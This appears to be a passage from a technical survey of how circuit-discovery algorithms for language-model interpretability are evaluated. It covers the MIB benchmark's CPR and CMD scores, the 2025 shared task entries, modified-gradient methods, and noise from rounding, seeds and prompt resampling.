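Zero and mean ablation probably agree better here than in faithfulness tests because ablating a circuit replaces only a small part of the model. A faithfulness test replaces almost everything outside the circuit, so damage from unsuitable values can build up more. Both measures also subtract the effect of ablating another set of components in the same way, which should cancel some of the damage that zeros do regardless of the circuit.

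## The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: two scores and several ablations

Li and Janson varied the ablation and always scored circuits by KL divergence. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, instead always evaluates circuits with resample ablation and gives each algorithm two scores. One measures how well its circuits do the task, and the other measures how closely they match the full model. Both scores use logit difference, but they often rank different algorithms first.

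### What the benchmark holds fixed

The circuit track uses four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe its tasks:

- IOI, with the usual Mary and John sentences.
- Arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
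- Multiple choice, with questions such as what colour a box is, right after the prompt has stated that the box is brown.
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part.

MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. That leaves 11 model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction as one task and the two parts of ARC as separate tasks.

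Each prompt comes with a fixed corrupted prompt, which usually has a different right answer. Faithfulness is Hanna and colleagues' normalised score, computed from logit differences, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

Researchers search for circuits on a training set and tune their settings on a validation set. The benchmark has two test sets, one public and one private. Researchers have to upload their circuits to the leaderboard to get a score on the private set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public ones, so a circuit can't score well there just by fitting particular names.

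The baselines are mostly attribution methods. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three kinds of ablation in the search, and two versions of EAP-IG. The "inputs" version blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, while the "activations" version blends the activations inside the model. They also ran node attribution patching (NAP), which scores whole components, and information flow routes, which trace how much each component contributes to later ones. Exact edge activation patching and UGS, the mask-training algorithm from the optimal ablation study, have scores on only three of the 11 pairs.

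The baselines don't include ACDC, subnetwork probing or Edge Pruning. One likely reason is that the benchmark requires circuits of nine fixed sizes, or a score for every edge from which it can build them, whereas the size of a circuit found by ACDC or subnetwork probing is known only after the search. Another likely reason is compute, since ACDC, like exact patching, needs a separate run for every edge. Edge Pruning can target a given size, but UGS already represents algorithms that train a mask on every edge, and Li and Janson had found that UGS performed better than both ACDC and hard concrete masks.

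### Two areas from one curve

Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives a curve for each algorithm. With $f(k)$ for the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better and zero is a perfect match.

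Suppose two methods each return circuits of four sizes, equally spaced:

| | Faithfulness at the four sizes | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5, 1.4, 1.5, 1.0 | **1.10** | 0.35 |
| Method B | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | **0.10** |

A scores better on CPR because two of its circuits have a larger logit difference than the full model. B scores better on CMD, which counts that excess as an error. Both scores are computed from the same metric, logit difference.

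The nine circuits are unevenly spaced in size, with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) adds the full model as a tenth point and joins the points with straight lines. Under this method, the circuit with 50% of the edges has 40% of the weight in the score, and the full model, which always scores 1, has 25%. The five circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer together have only 3.4%.

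The random baseline confirms these weights. If randomly chosen edges recover nothing until the graph is complete, the rule gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which are exactly the random baseline's scores for IOI on GPT-2.

This makes MIB a weak test of small circuits. An algorithm could fail completely at every size up to 2%, be perfect from 5% onwards, and still get a CMD of about 0.03. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG score 0.03 for IOI on GPT-2, which is compatible with Hanna and colleagues' earlier results, where circuits for this task plateaued at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with up to 1,000 edges, or 3% of the graph.

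### The two scores judge different circuits

Most of MIB's baselines use a different set of circuits for each score, whereas the worked example assumes one set for both. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. An edge that works strongly against the right answer therefore enters the CMD circuits early and the CPR circuits last.

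The published numbers also show that the circuits differ. If both scores came from the same circuits, then

$$|1 - \mathrm{CPR}| = \left|\int_0^1 (1 - f(k))\,dk\right| \le \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk = \mathrm{CMD}$$

For IOI on Gemma-2, EAP-IG (inputs) has a CPR of 3.20, so its CMD would have to be at least 2.20. It is 0.04.

A CPR of 3.20 is also remarkably high. The full model contributes a 1 to the average, so the circuits' faithfulness must average about 3.9. If the full model had a logit difference of 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, a faithfulness of 3.9 would mean a logit difference of about 20. Conmy and colleagues saw values like that when subnetwork probing over-optimised logit difference, and they treated them as a failure, but here they raise CPR and so count as success.

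### The order under each score

These are the averages over all 11 pairs. The last column gives the ROC AUC for recovering a known circuit from InterpBench, which MIB reports separately:

| Algorithm | Ablation in the search | CPR | CMD | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Resample | **1.56** | **0.07** | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Resample | 1.30 | 0.10 | **0.81** |
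| EAP | Resample | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG (inputs) has the best average on both faithfulness scores but ranks last of the four algorithms at recovering the known circuit. EAP is far behind both versions of EAP-IG on CPR but ranks between them on CMD.

The averages hide changes within single pairs. Among EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, all searching with resample ablation, the leader definitely changes with the score on four of the 11 pairs:

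| Model and task | First by CPR | First by CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, IOI | EAP-IG (inputs), 3.20 | EAP-IG (activations), 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | EAP-IG (inputs), 1.16 | EAP-IG (activations), 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | EAP-IG (inputs), 1.05 | EAP, 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1, ARC challenge | EAP-IG (inputs), 0.98 | EAP, 0.18 |

On multiple choice with Gemma-2, EAP-IG (inputs) ranks first by both scores. The other six task-model pairs have ties for first place, mostly by CMD, so two decimal places are too few to tell whether both scores have the same leader.

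On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, the node-level method NAP with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.87, well above every edge-level baseline. Its CMD is 0.33, more than three times that of EAP. Circuits made of whole components evidently perform strongly on this task, but their performance differs from the model's. On both ARC tasks with Llama-3.1, the same method has a CPR of 0.26, about what randomly chosen edges would get.

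EAP came last in Gupta and colleagues' ranking on InterpBench, but in MIB's AUC column it is slightly ahead of EAP-IG (inputs). The search objective may explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues used cross-entropy, while MIB's searches may have used logit difference, as its evaluation does.

### Mean and optimal ablation in the search

EAP is the only algorithm that MIB lists with several ablations. The ablation applies only to the search, where it determines the activation difference that EAP multiplies by the gradient. The evaluation always uses resampled activations, which gives the resample version an advantage because its search uses the same ablation.

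EAP does better with resample ablation than with mean ablation on all 11 pairs by CMD, and on nine of them by CPR. The two exceptions are IOI on Qwen-2.5, where mean ablation raises CPR from 0.26 to 0.71, and IOI on Llama-3.1, where it raises CPR from 0.85 to 0.98.

Switching EAP to mean ablation rarely changes which algorithm ranks first alone. By CMD, EAP loses sole first place on multiple choice with Llama-3.1 and a tie for first on four other task-model pairs. By CPR, EAP does not lead on any pair with either ablation. EAP-IG's rank might also have changed with mean ablation, but MIB tested it only with resampling.

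Three pairs have results for more algorithms, including EAP with the trained constants of optimal ablation. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD:

| Algorithm | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | **2.30** / **0.02** | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 / 0.03 | **1.63** / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 1.82 / 0.03 | **1.63** / **0.01** | 0.77 / **0.05** |
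| EAP, resample | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.29 / 0.11 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | **1.17** / 0.20 |

EAP does worse on CMD with optimal ablation than with resampling on all three pairs, and on GPT-2 its CMD is ten times higher. This is weak evidence about optimal ablation as Li and Janson proposed it, because they also used the constants in the evaluation, whereas the benchmark replaces an edge's value with activations from a prompt with a different answer. Ablating with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible poorly predicts the effect of that replacement.

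The order of the three ablations reverses on the known circuit from InterpBench. EAP recovers this circuit best with mean ablation (0.78), then optimal ablation (0.77), then resampling (0.73). The gaps are small and come from a single circuit, but they again show that resemblance to a reference circuit is different from faithfulness.

UGS's mediocre CPR has little to do with its quality. Li and Janson designed UGS to search with KL divergence, so it optimizes circuits to match the full model, while CPR rewards a higher logit difference. A perfect match at every circuit size would have a CPR of 1.00, which is lower than plain EAP's 1.20. UGS also gives each edge a probability, which can't be negative, so ranking edges by signed or by absolute values produces the same circuits. Its GPT-2 scores fit this, since circuits that perform slightly below the full model would get a CPR of 0.97 and a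 CMD of 0.03.

Exact patching shows that accurate individual scores don't guarantee a good circuit. It ranks first on GPT-2 by both of the benchmark's scores, but for IOI on Qwen-2.5 its CMD is 0.49, far worse than the 0.01 or 0.02 of EAP-IG, a fast substitute for it. This failure is much larger than any that Hanna and colleagues reported for exact patching.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

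Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, applied Edge Pruning to the benchmark. They ranked the edges in each layer by absolute EAP-IG score and set the initial masks so that higher-ranked edges were initially more likely to be kept. They then trained the masks for 1,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original method.

Edge Pruning's masks have no sign, which would have been a handicap on CPR, as it is for UGS. The team therefore added signs afterwards, reusing those from EAP-IG for Qwen-2.5. For GPT-2, they took the gradient of a metric with respect to each mask, which indicates whether more of that edge would help or hurt.

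They also averaged the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG (the parallel ensemble), and averaged these three with those of warm-started Edge Pruning (the hybrid ensemble).

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to build a circuit from them, using three techniques:

- Bootstrapping computes the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data and drops edges whose sign is uncertain. On IOI with GPT-2, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.
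- A positive–negative ratio reserves a set share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the rest by absolute score.
- Integer linear programming replaces greedy selection with an exact search for the connected circuit with the highest total score.

These are the average scores on the private test set for the three pairs that both teams entered (IOI on GPT-2, and IOI and multiple choice on Qwen-2.5):

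| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs), the baseline | 1.59 | **0.03** |
| Parallel ensemble | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Warm-started Edge Pruning | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | **1.83** | **0.03** |
| Nikankin and colleagues' selection | 1.55 | 0.04 |

The hybrid ensemble is clearly ahead on CPR, but on CMD it only ties with the baseline and is slightly worse on both IOI pairs. Mondorf and colleagues tuned Edge Pruning to minimise CMD minus CPR. Since CPR is usually above 1 and CMD below 0.1, minimising this difference mostly means raising CPR, so it is not surprising that the ensemble gained more on CPR than on CMD.

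Arad and colleagues give a more favourable account, reporting that the entries match or beat even the strongest baselines. But their table's row for EAP-IG (inputs) repeats the method's scores on the public test set, although the caption refers to the private one. For multiple choice on Qwen-2.5, the method's CMD is 0.08 on the public set and 0.05 on the private set. Nikankin and colleagues' entry ties with the private baseline scores or does worse on all three task-model pairs they share, by both measures. The entry also has results for other models, but these papers give no private baseline for them.

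The third entry, by Brunello and colleagues, scores entire paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. It did well on IOI with GPT-2 (CPR 2.24, CMD 0.02) but badly on the same task with Qwen-2.5 (CPR 0.35, CMD 0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

Nikankin and colleagues' validation results show this dependence for bootstrapping, which raised CPR on all six pairs they tried but worsened CMD on four. For IOI on Qwen-2.5, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, while CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285. They recommended bootstrapping for CPR and the positive–negative ratio for CMD, each combined with integer programming. On the public test set, each combination beat greedy selection on four of six pairs, mostly by small margins.

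The exact search found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the weakness is in the EAP-IG scores themselves. This fits Syed and colleagues' finding that EAP's estimated effects match the true effects poorly.

Even with a shared benchmark, the same algorithm can get quite different scores. Nikankin and colleagues got a CPR of 5.62 for IOI on Gemma-2 when they ran EAP-IG with greedy selection, compared with 3.20 in MIB's table for the public test set. That difference is larger than most gaps between algorithms. Mondorf and colleagues couldn't reproduce the baselines exactly either. Implementation details may be part of the reason. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that MIB's EAP-IG, when run with a single step, uses the gradient on the corrupted prompt, whereas Hanna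 and colleagues' formula would use the gradient on the clean one.

### Modified gradients on Llama 3.1

Two later methods keep EAP's formula and change how the gradient travels backwards through the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests relevance patching (RelP) on MIB, and Edin and colleagues test their own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). Both methods treat the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant and halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Without the halving, the estimate counts such an input twice. For example, if the output is $x \cdot x$ and $x$ goes from 3 to 0, the output changes by 9, but the gradient of 6 at $x = 3$ gives an estimate of 18.

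The two methods differ in how they handle attention. RelP treats the attention weights as constants, so it ignores an edge's influence on where a head attends. GIM tries to keep that influence and correct for what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of either position just moves attention to the other, and the head's output doesn't change. The gradient shows why. With $a_j$ for the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ for the resulting attention weight, and $g_j$ for the effect of that weight on the output $z$,

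$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all positions with substantial attention weight have the same effect, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero, and so is the gradient. This is another OR gate, like the one ACDC failed on. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights with a temperature of 2, which spreads them more evenly. Positions with different information then contribute more to the gradient, so it no longer vanishes.

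GIM outperforms EAP-IG (inputs) under CPR but not under CMD. It has the better CPR on all 11 pairs, averaging 2.13 to EAP-IG's 1.56. Its CMD is better on three pairs, worse on four and tied on four, and both methods average 0.07. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be especially good at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which would improve its CPR but not its CMD.

RelP has results only for Llama-3.1, and only for CMD. These are the averages over that model's five tasks:

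| Algorithm | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| GIM | **1.66** | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| EAP | 0.80 | **0.08** |
| RelP | not reported | **0.08** |

Among the four algorithms with both scores, EAP ranks last by CPR and first by CMD. GIM ranks first by CPR and third by CMD.

RelP's average on MIB equals plain EAP's, so the figures don't support the claim in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark. RelP leads alone on only one of the five tasks, the ARC challenge questions, where it scores 0.15 against EAP's 0.18. It ties for first on IOI and arithmetic and trails EAP on multiple choice and easy ARC. The reported scores also come from the best of several RelP variants. RelP does beat both versions of EAP-IG on average, but so does EAP, whose position reverses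 under CPR. How RelP would rank by CPR is therefore an open question.

### Should CMD count negative edges?

Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because an algorithm can get a better CMD by missing a strong negative edge. An algorithm that finds the edge gives it a high absolute score, so the edge enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

A small example bears them out. Suppose a model's logit difference of 3 is the sum of four edges' contributions, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and −2, and the fully ablated model scores 0. The circuits grow by one edge at a time:

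| Order in which the edges enter | Faithfulness | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| By absolute score: 2.5, −2, 1.5, 1 | 0.83, 0.17, 0.67, 1 | 0.33 |
| Negative edge missed: 2.5, 1.5, 1, −2 | 0.83, 1.33, 1.67, 1 | 0.29 |
| Negative edge third: 2.5, 1.5, −2, 1 | 0.83, 1.33, 0.67, 1 | **0.21** |

The algorithm in the first row gets every contribution right but scores worse than the one in the second row, which missed the negative edge. The third row uses the same correct contributions as the first and scores better than both. So the problem is in the rule for turning scores into circuits, and distance from the full model can still be used as the measure. MIB also accepts finished circuits instead of edge scores, so researchers don't have to use the absolute ranking.

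Nikankin and colleagues' positive–negative ratio is a practical attempt at the third row. They had also noticed that ranking by absolute score can select too many negative edges. With greedy selection, their ratio lowered CMD for IOI on GPT-2 from 0.041 to 0.022. But across all six pairs, it improved CMD on three and worsened it on three, so an excess of negative edges can't be the only problem with the CMD circuits.

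Dropping CMD would leave only CPR, which has the opposite bias. Circuits score best on CPR when they leave out negative edges for as long as possible, so a circuit for IOI can score very well without the Negative Name Mover heads.

According to the *MIB* project page, the benchmark has two scores because researchers mean two things by a circuit. CPR is for those who want the part of the model responsible for doing the task well, and CMD is for those who want the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. Arad and colleagues add that CMD suits cases where the behaviour is undesirable, since there is no point in finding a circuit that performs it better than the model does. Some later work has followed the advice to state the choice openly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) adopts MIB's categories of attribution methods, but first checks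 that its chosen metric tracks the behaviour being studied.

KL divergence rewards a circuit for matching the model and also covers the whole vocabulary, and the 2023 comparison did not establish how much each property contributed to its effect. CPR and CMD differ only in whether they reward matching the model. Switching between them, with the corresponding change in how edges are ranked, is enough to change the leader on at least four of 11 pairs. CMD still ignores every token except the two answers, and because it uses average logit differences, a circuit can score well without reproducing the model's mistakes.

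## How much of a change in order could be noise

Some changes of leader on MIB depend on very small gaps. For multiple choice on Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG (inputs) leads by CPR, but EAP-IG (activations) leads by CMD, with 0.05 against 0.08. EAP-IG (inputs) also scores 0.05 on the benchmark's private test set, so changing the test prompts moved its CMD score by as much as the gap between the two algorithms. Attributing a swap to the metric or the ablation requires knowing how much an algorithm's score varies when neither changes. This variation can come from numerical rounding, the random seed or the sample of prompts. A difference in evaluation code can also look like a difference between algorithms.

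### Rounding errors in KL divergence

An exact search with KL divergence scores each edge by how much the output changes when that edge is removed. Removing most edges barely changes the output, so most scores are tiny, and standard software calculates tiny KL divergences inaccurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this inaccuracy in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

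The trouble is that the divergence between two similar distributions is a small difference between much larger terms. Suppose the full model gives two names 50% each, and removing an edge changes this to 50.01% and 49.99%. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5001} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4999} \approx -0.00009999 + 0.00010001 = 0.00000002$$

Single precision, the usual number format, stores about seven significant digits. The log probabilities here are about −0.69, and rounding can shift each of them by up to 0.00000003, which is more than the divergence. The computed result can be zero, twice the true value or negative, which is impossible for a real KL divergence. An edge with half the effect on the probabilities has a quarter of the divergence but the same rounding error, so the relative error grows quickly as edges become less important.

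Yang and colleagues scored edges one at a time with Miller and colleagues' auto_circuit library and compared each score with a double-precision calculation from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. The table also shows how many of the true top 1,000 edges the library's scores recovered:

| Task and model | Wrong, single precision | Top 1,000 recovered | Wrong, half precision | Top 1,000 recovered |
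|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 81% | 96% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 2% | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 81% | 38% |

With single precision, the errors are concentrated in scores below about 0.000001. The largest edges keep their order, because an error of 0.0000001 is negligible for an edge that scores 0.01. The order of the smallest edges is partly accidental, so which of them pass a threshold set at that level is partly accidental too. GPT-2 medium has more wrong scores than GPT-2 small because its edges matter less individually. Its median score is 0.00000003, compared with 0.0000009 for GPT-2 small.

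Few published rankings depend on edges this small. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried ACDC thresholds down to one millionth on Pythia models, but the lowest they chose for their final circuits was 0.00025, which is 250 times higher. A rounding error could change whether ACDC keeps an edge only if the edge's effect almost exactly equals the threshold. The errors matter more when a circuit has to include 20% or 50% of all edges, because the cutoff then falls among edges with almost no effect.

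Rounding error affects logit difference less. In the example above, the edge changes the logit difference by 0.0004, which is 20,000 times its KL divergence and easy to measure in single precision. The two metrics could therefore rank the least important edges differently just because the KL divergence scores are mostly rounding error.

Rounding errors are about 8,000 times larger in half precision than in single precision, which puts them in the range of ACDC's lower thresholds. Even a small share of wrong scores can change the ranking substantially. On Greater-Than, only 7% of the half-precision scores are wrong, but the ranking loses 30% of the true top 1,000 edges. These figures exclude any errors that half precision causes inside the model, since the reference uses the same stored logits. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw numerical discrepancies on Pythia with bfloat16, another 16-bit format,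 and ran all their searches in single precision.

One fix is to compute the divergence directly from the logits as a sum of terms that can't be negative. With this method, Yang and colleagues found no wrong edge scores in single precision and at most 0.02% wrong scores in half precision.

Rounding may also be why the 2023 comparison has any results for HISP with KL divergence. On the intact model the gradient should be exactly zero, but PyTorch can return a small nonzero value because it subtracts two separately rounded versions of the same probabilities. HISP would then rank components by rounding error, and its output would not show this.

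### A different random seed

Rounding is a minor concern for the results in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, because the KL divergences of whole circuits are mostly well above 0.1. Sparsity and KL divergence also hardly changed with the random seed, even though Edge Pruning trains tens of thousands of masks from a random start. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with 12 seeds on each of three tasks, at target sparsities of 97.5% for IOI, 99.0% for Greater-Than and 97.0% for Gendered Pronoun.

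The edges changed much more. The intersection over union of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Across the 66 pairs of circuits per task, most values were between 0.5 and 0.7. Two circuits of equal size share two thirds of their edges at 0.5 and 82% at 0.7. An IOI circuit at the target sparsity has about 810 edges, so a second run would replace roughly 140 to 270 of them. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random circuits of that size would share only about 20 edges.

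Edge Pruning's lead over ACDC on KL divergence is much too large to come from the seed, but it nearly tied with Gu and colleagues' hybrid method. The hybrid was ahead by 0.002 on KL divergence and behind by 0.06 on logit difference. That 0.002 lead is a fifteenth of the change Bhaskar and colleagues got by doubling the number of examples, so this reversal is hardly evidence that the metric matters.

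Comparisons with a reference circuit are more sensitive to the random seed because they depend on exactly which edges an algorithm selects. Edge Pruning and ACDC had nearly equal AUCs, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't report AUCs for separate seeds, so the order on either task might reverse in another run.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC, which doesn't start from random masks, could still return slightly different circuits when rerun with identical seeds. Tiny numerical differences may be enough to change whether an edge near the threshold is removed, and each removal affects all later tests.

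### A different sample of prompts

The 12 seeds all used the same training examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the examples by bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original one and allows repeats. A resample of the same size leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They ran EAP-IG on 100 resamples for each model and task and compared every pair of circuits by intersection over union (the Jaccard index).

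Each cell gives the average overlap, then the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differed from the full model's:

| Model | IOI | Subject–verb agreement | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 11% | 1.00 / 8% | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 / 66% | 0.66 / 80% | 0.42 / 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 / 69% | 0.69 / 75% | 0.33 / 21% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight results passes.

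Circuits change with the sample of prompts because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In exact measurements on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error tenfold, so an EAP score would often still be uncertain by 10% or more. Edges that score far above the cutoff stay in the circuit, but those close to it may enter or drop out when the prompts change. Exact patching would reduce this problem but not remove it.

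The low overlaps for Llama may be due more to the very small circuits than to EAP-IG. When Méloux and colleagues tried different settings on the instruction-tuned model, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of only 0.71. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to the comparisons of algorithms.

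The study also indicates how much a score can vary. On IOI, the 11% disagreement has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across resamples. If two algorithms varied this much independently, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points. The study's KL figures are less useful here. It reports a KL divergence of zero for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, which would mean identical outputs, but the circuits disagree with the model on 8% of prompts.

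Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling. They conclude that circuits are somewhat more robust to changes in wording than to resampling. But for IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, disagreement with the model also fell from 66% to 15% with newly generated data. Resampling alone is unlikely to account for so large a gap, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way too.

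On the instruction-tuned Llama, EAP-IG's Greater-Than circuit had 28 edges when the search used mean ablation and 16 when it used resample ablation. The overlap of 0.57 implies that all 16 were among the 28. On subject–verb agreement, the two circuits had 24 and 25 edges and an overlap of 0.96. The bootstrap overlaps for the same model and tasks were 0.33 and 0.69, so switching the ablation changed these circuits less than resampling the prompts did. Switching the ablation also changed the circuits' disagreement with the model by one or two points, which is within one standard deviation of the bootstrap results.

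Another version of mean ablation, which apparently uses a separate mean for each token position, had a much larger effect. It raised disagreement on Greater-Than from 19% to 41%. The bootstrap standard deviation there is 2.4 points, so the change is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

Circuits that share few edges can also score almost the same. The lowest overlap on Greater-Than, 0.086, is between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. Their predictions differ from the model's on 20% and 19% of prompts.

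ACDC's choice of edges also varies much more between runs than its circuits' performance does. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on three independent sets of prompts for a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". The average overlap between the runs' circuits ranged from 0.795 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.385 in the largest. But circuits were about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. A small change in order is therefore less trustworthy when the score is overlap with a reference circuit.

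### Keeping whole components or only the selected edges

Two studies can also keep different amounts of the model intact when they evaluate the same circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a component with at least one selected edge.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy on the copying task. They searched for circuits under five conditions that varied how common the tokens were, then took the core of edges that appeared in the circuits for every condition. Depending on the model, this core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

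These gaps are for an incomplete circuit. The full ACDC circuits already score between 0.88 and 0.96 at edge level in the four larger models, so source-level evaluation could add at most 0.12. EAP-IG's circuits have much more room to improve:

| Model | ACDC | EAP-IG, same number of edges | EAP-IG, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 (2 times the edges) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 (3 times) |
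| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 (3 times) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 (5 times) |

All of these are edge-level accuracies, and the gaps between circuits of equal size are far too large to be noise. The gaps partly reflect how edges were selected, not only the quality of EAP-IG's scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges, which can leave a circuit disconnected. Hanna and colleagues had introduced greedy selection to reduce this problem.

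Source-level evaluation would repair many of the broken connections. It could raise EAP-IG's scores a lot and ACDC's only slightly, so it might remove most of ACDC's lead. Nobody has tested whether it would reverse the order, since Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't rank the algorithms at source level.

Source-level evaluation could reverse the ranking of two algorithms. GPT-2 small has 157 components that send edges, counting the token embeddings. Suppose one algorithm selects 300 edges that start from 150 different components, and another selects 300 that start from 30. Although both circuits have the same number of edges, source-level evaluation would keep nearly the whole model for the first and a much smaller part for the second. The first would probably score higher even if its 300 edges did nothing useful by themselves.

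### What a comparison has to report

A comparison should run each algorithm several times, with new seeds and new samples of prompts, and report the spread. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. With the standard deviation of 2.7 points from the GPT-2 bootstrap, five runs of each algorithm would reduce the standard error of the difference to 1.7 points. Repeating runs is quick for EAP but slow for ACDC, which took up to 3.5 hours per circuit on Pythia. The comparison should also process the resulting circuits in the same way for both algorithms. Combining circuits from several ACDC runs raised accuracy by about 5 points, enough to overtake a close competitor that ran only once.

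**Paired differences for each task.** Tasks differ in difficulty, so averages over tasks can hide a consistent lead or create the impression of one. It is better to subtract one algorithm's score from the other's on the same task and, where possible, on the same resampled prompts. The AUCs from the 2023 comparison, all with resample ablation, show what this adds:

| Task | ACDC's lead over SP, KL divergence | ACDC's lead over SP, task metric | Change |
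|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | +0.046 | −0.118 | −0.164 |
| Greater-Than | +0.047 | −0.351 | −0.398 |
| Docstring | +0.045 | +0.030 | −0.015 |

ACDC's lead with KL divergence is small, but it is almost the same on all three tasks, which makes it more credible than a lead on one task would be. Changing the metric has a large effect on two tasks but may have none on Docstring, where we can't tell without repeated runs whether the change of 0.015 is real.

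The last column is the one to test, because ACDC can be significantly ahead with one metric and not with another even if the metric makes no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues had a similar result with ablations when they studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. They tested whether circuits did better on nouns of the same frequency as those used to find them. The advantage was 1.9 percentage points with resample ablation, which was statistically significant, and 0.2 points with zero ablation, which was not. But a direct comparison of the two ablations found no significant difference (p = 0.22).

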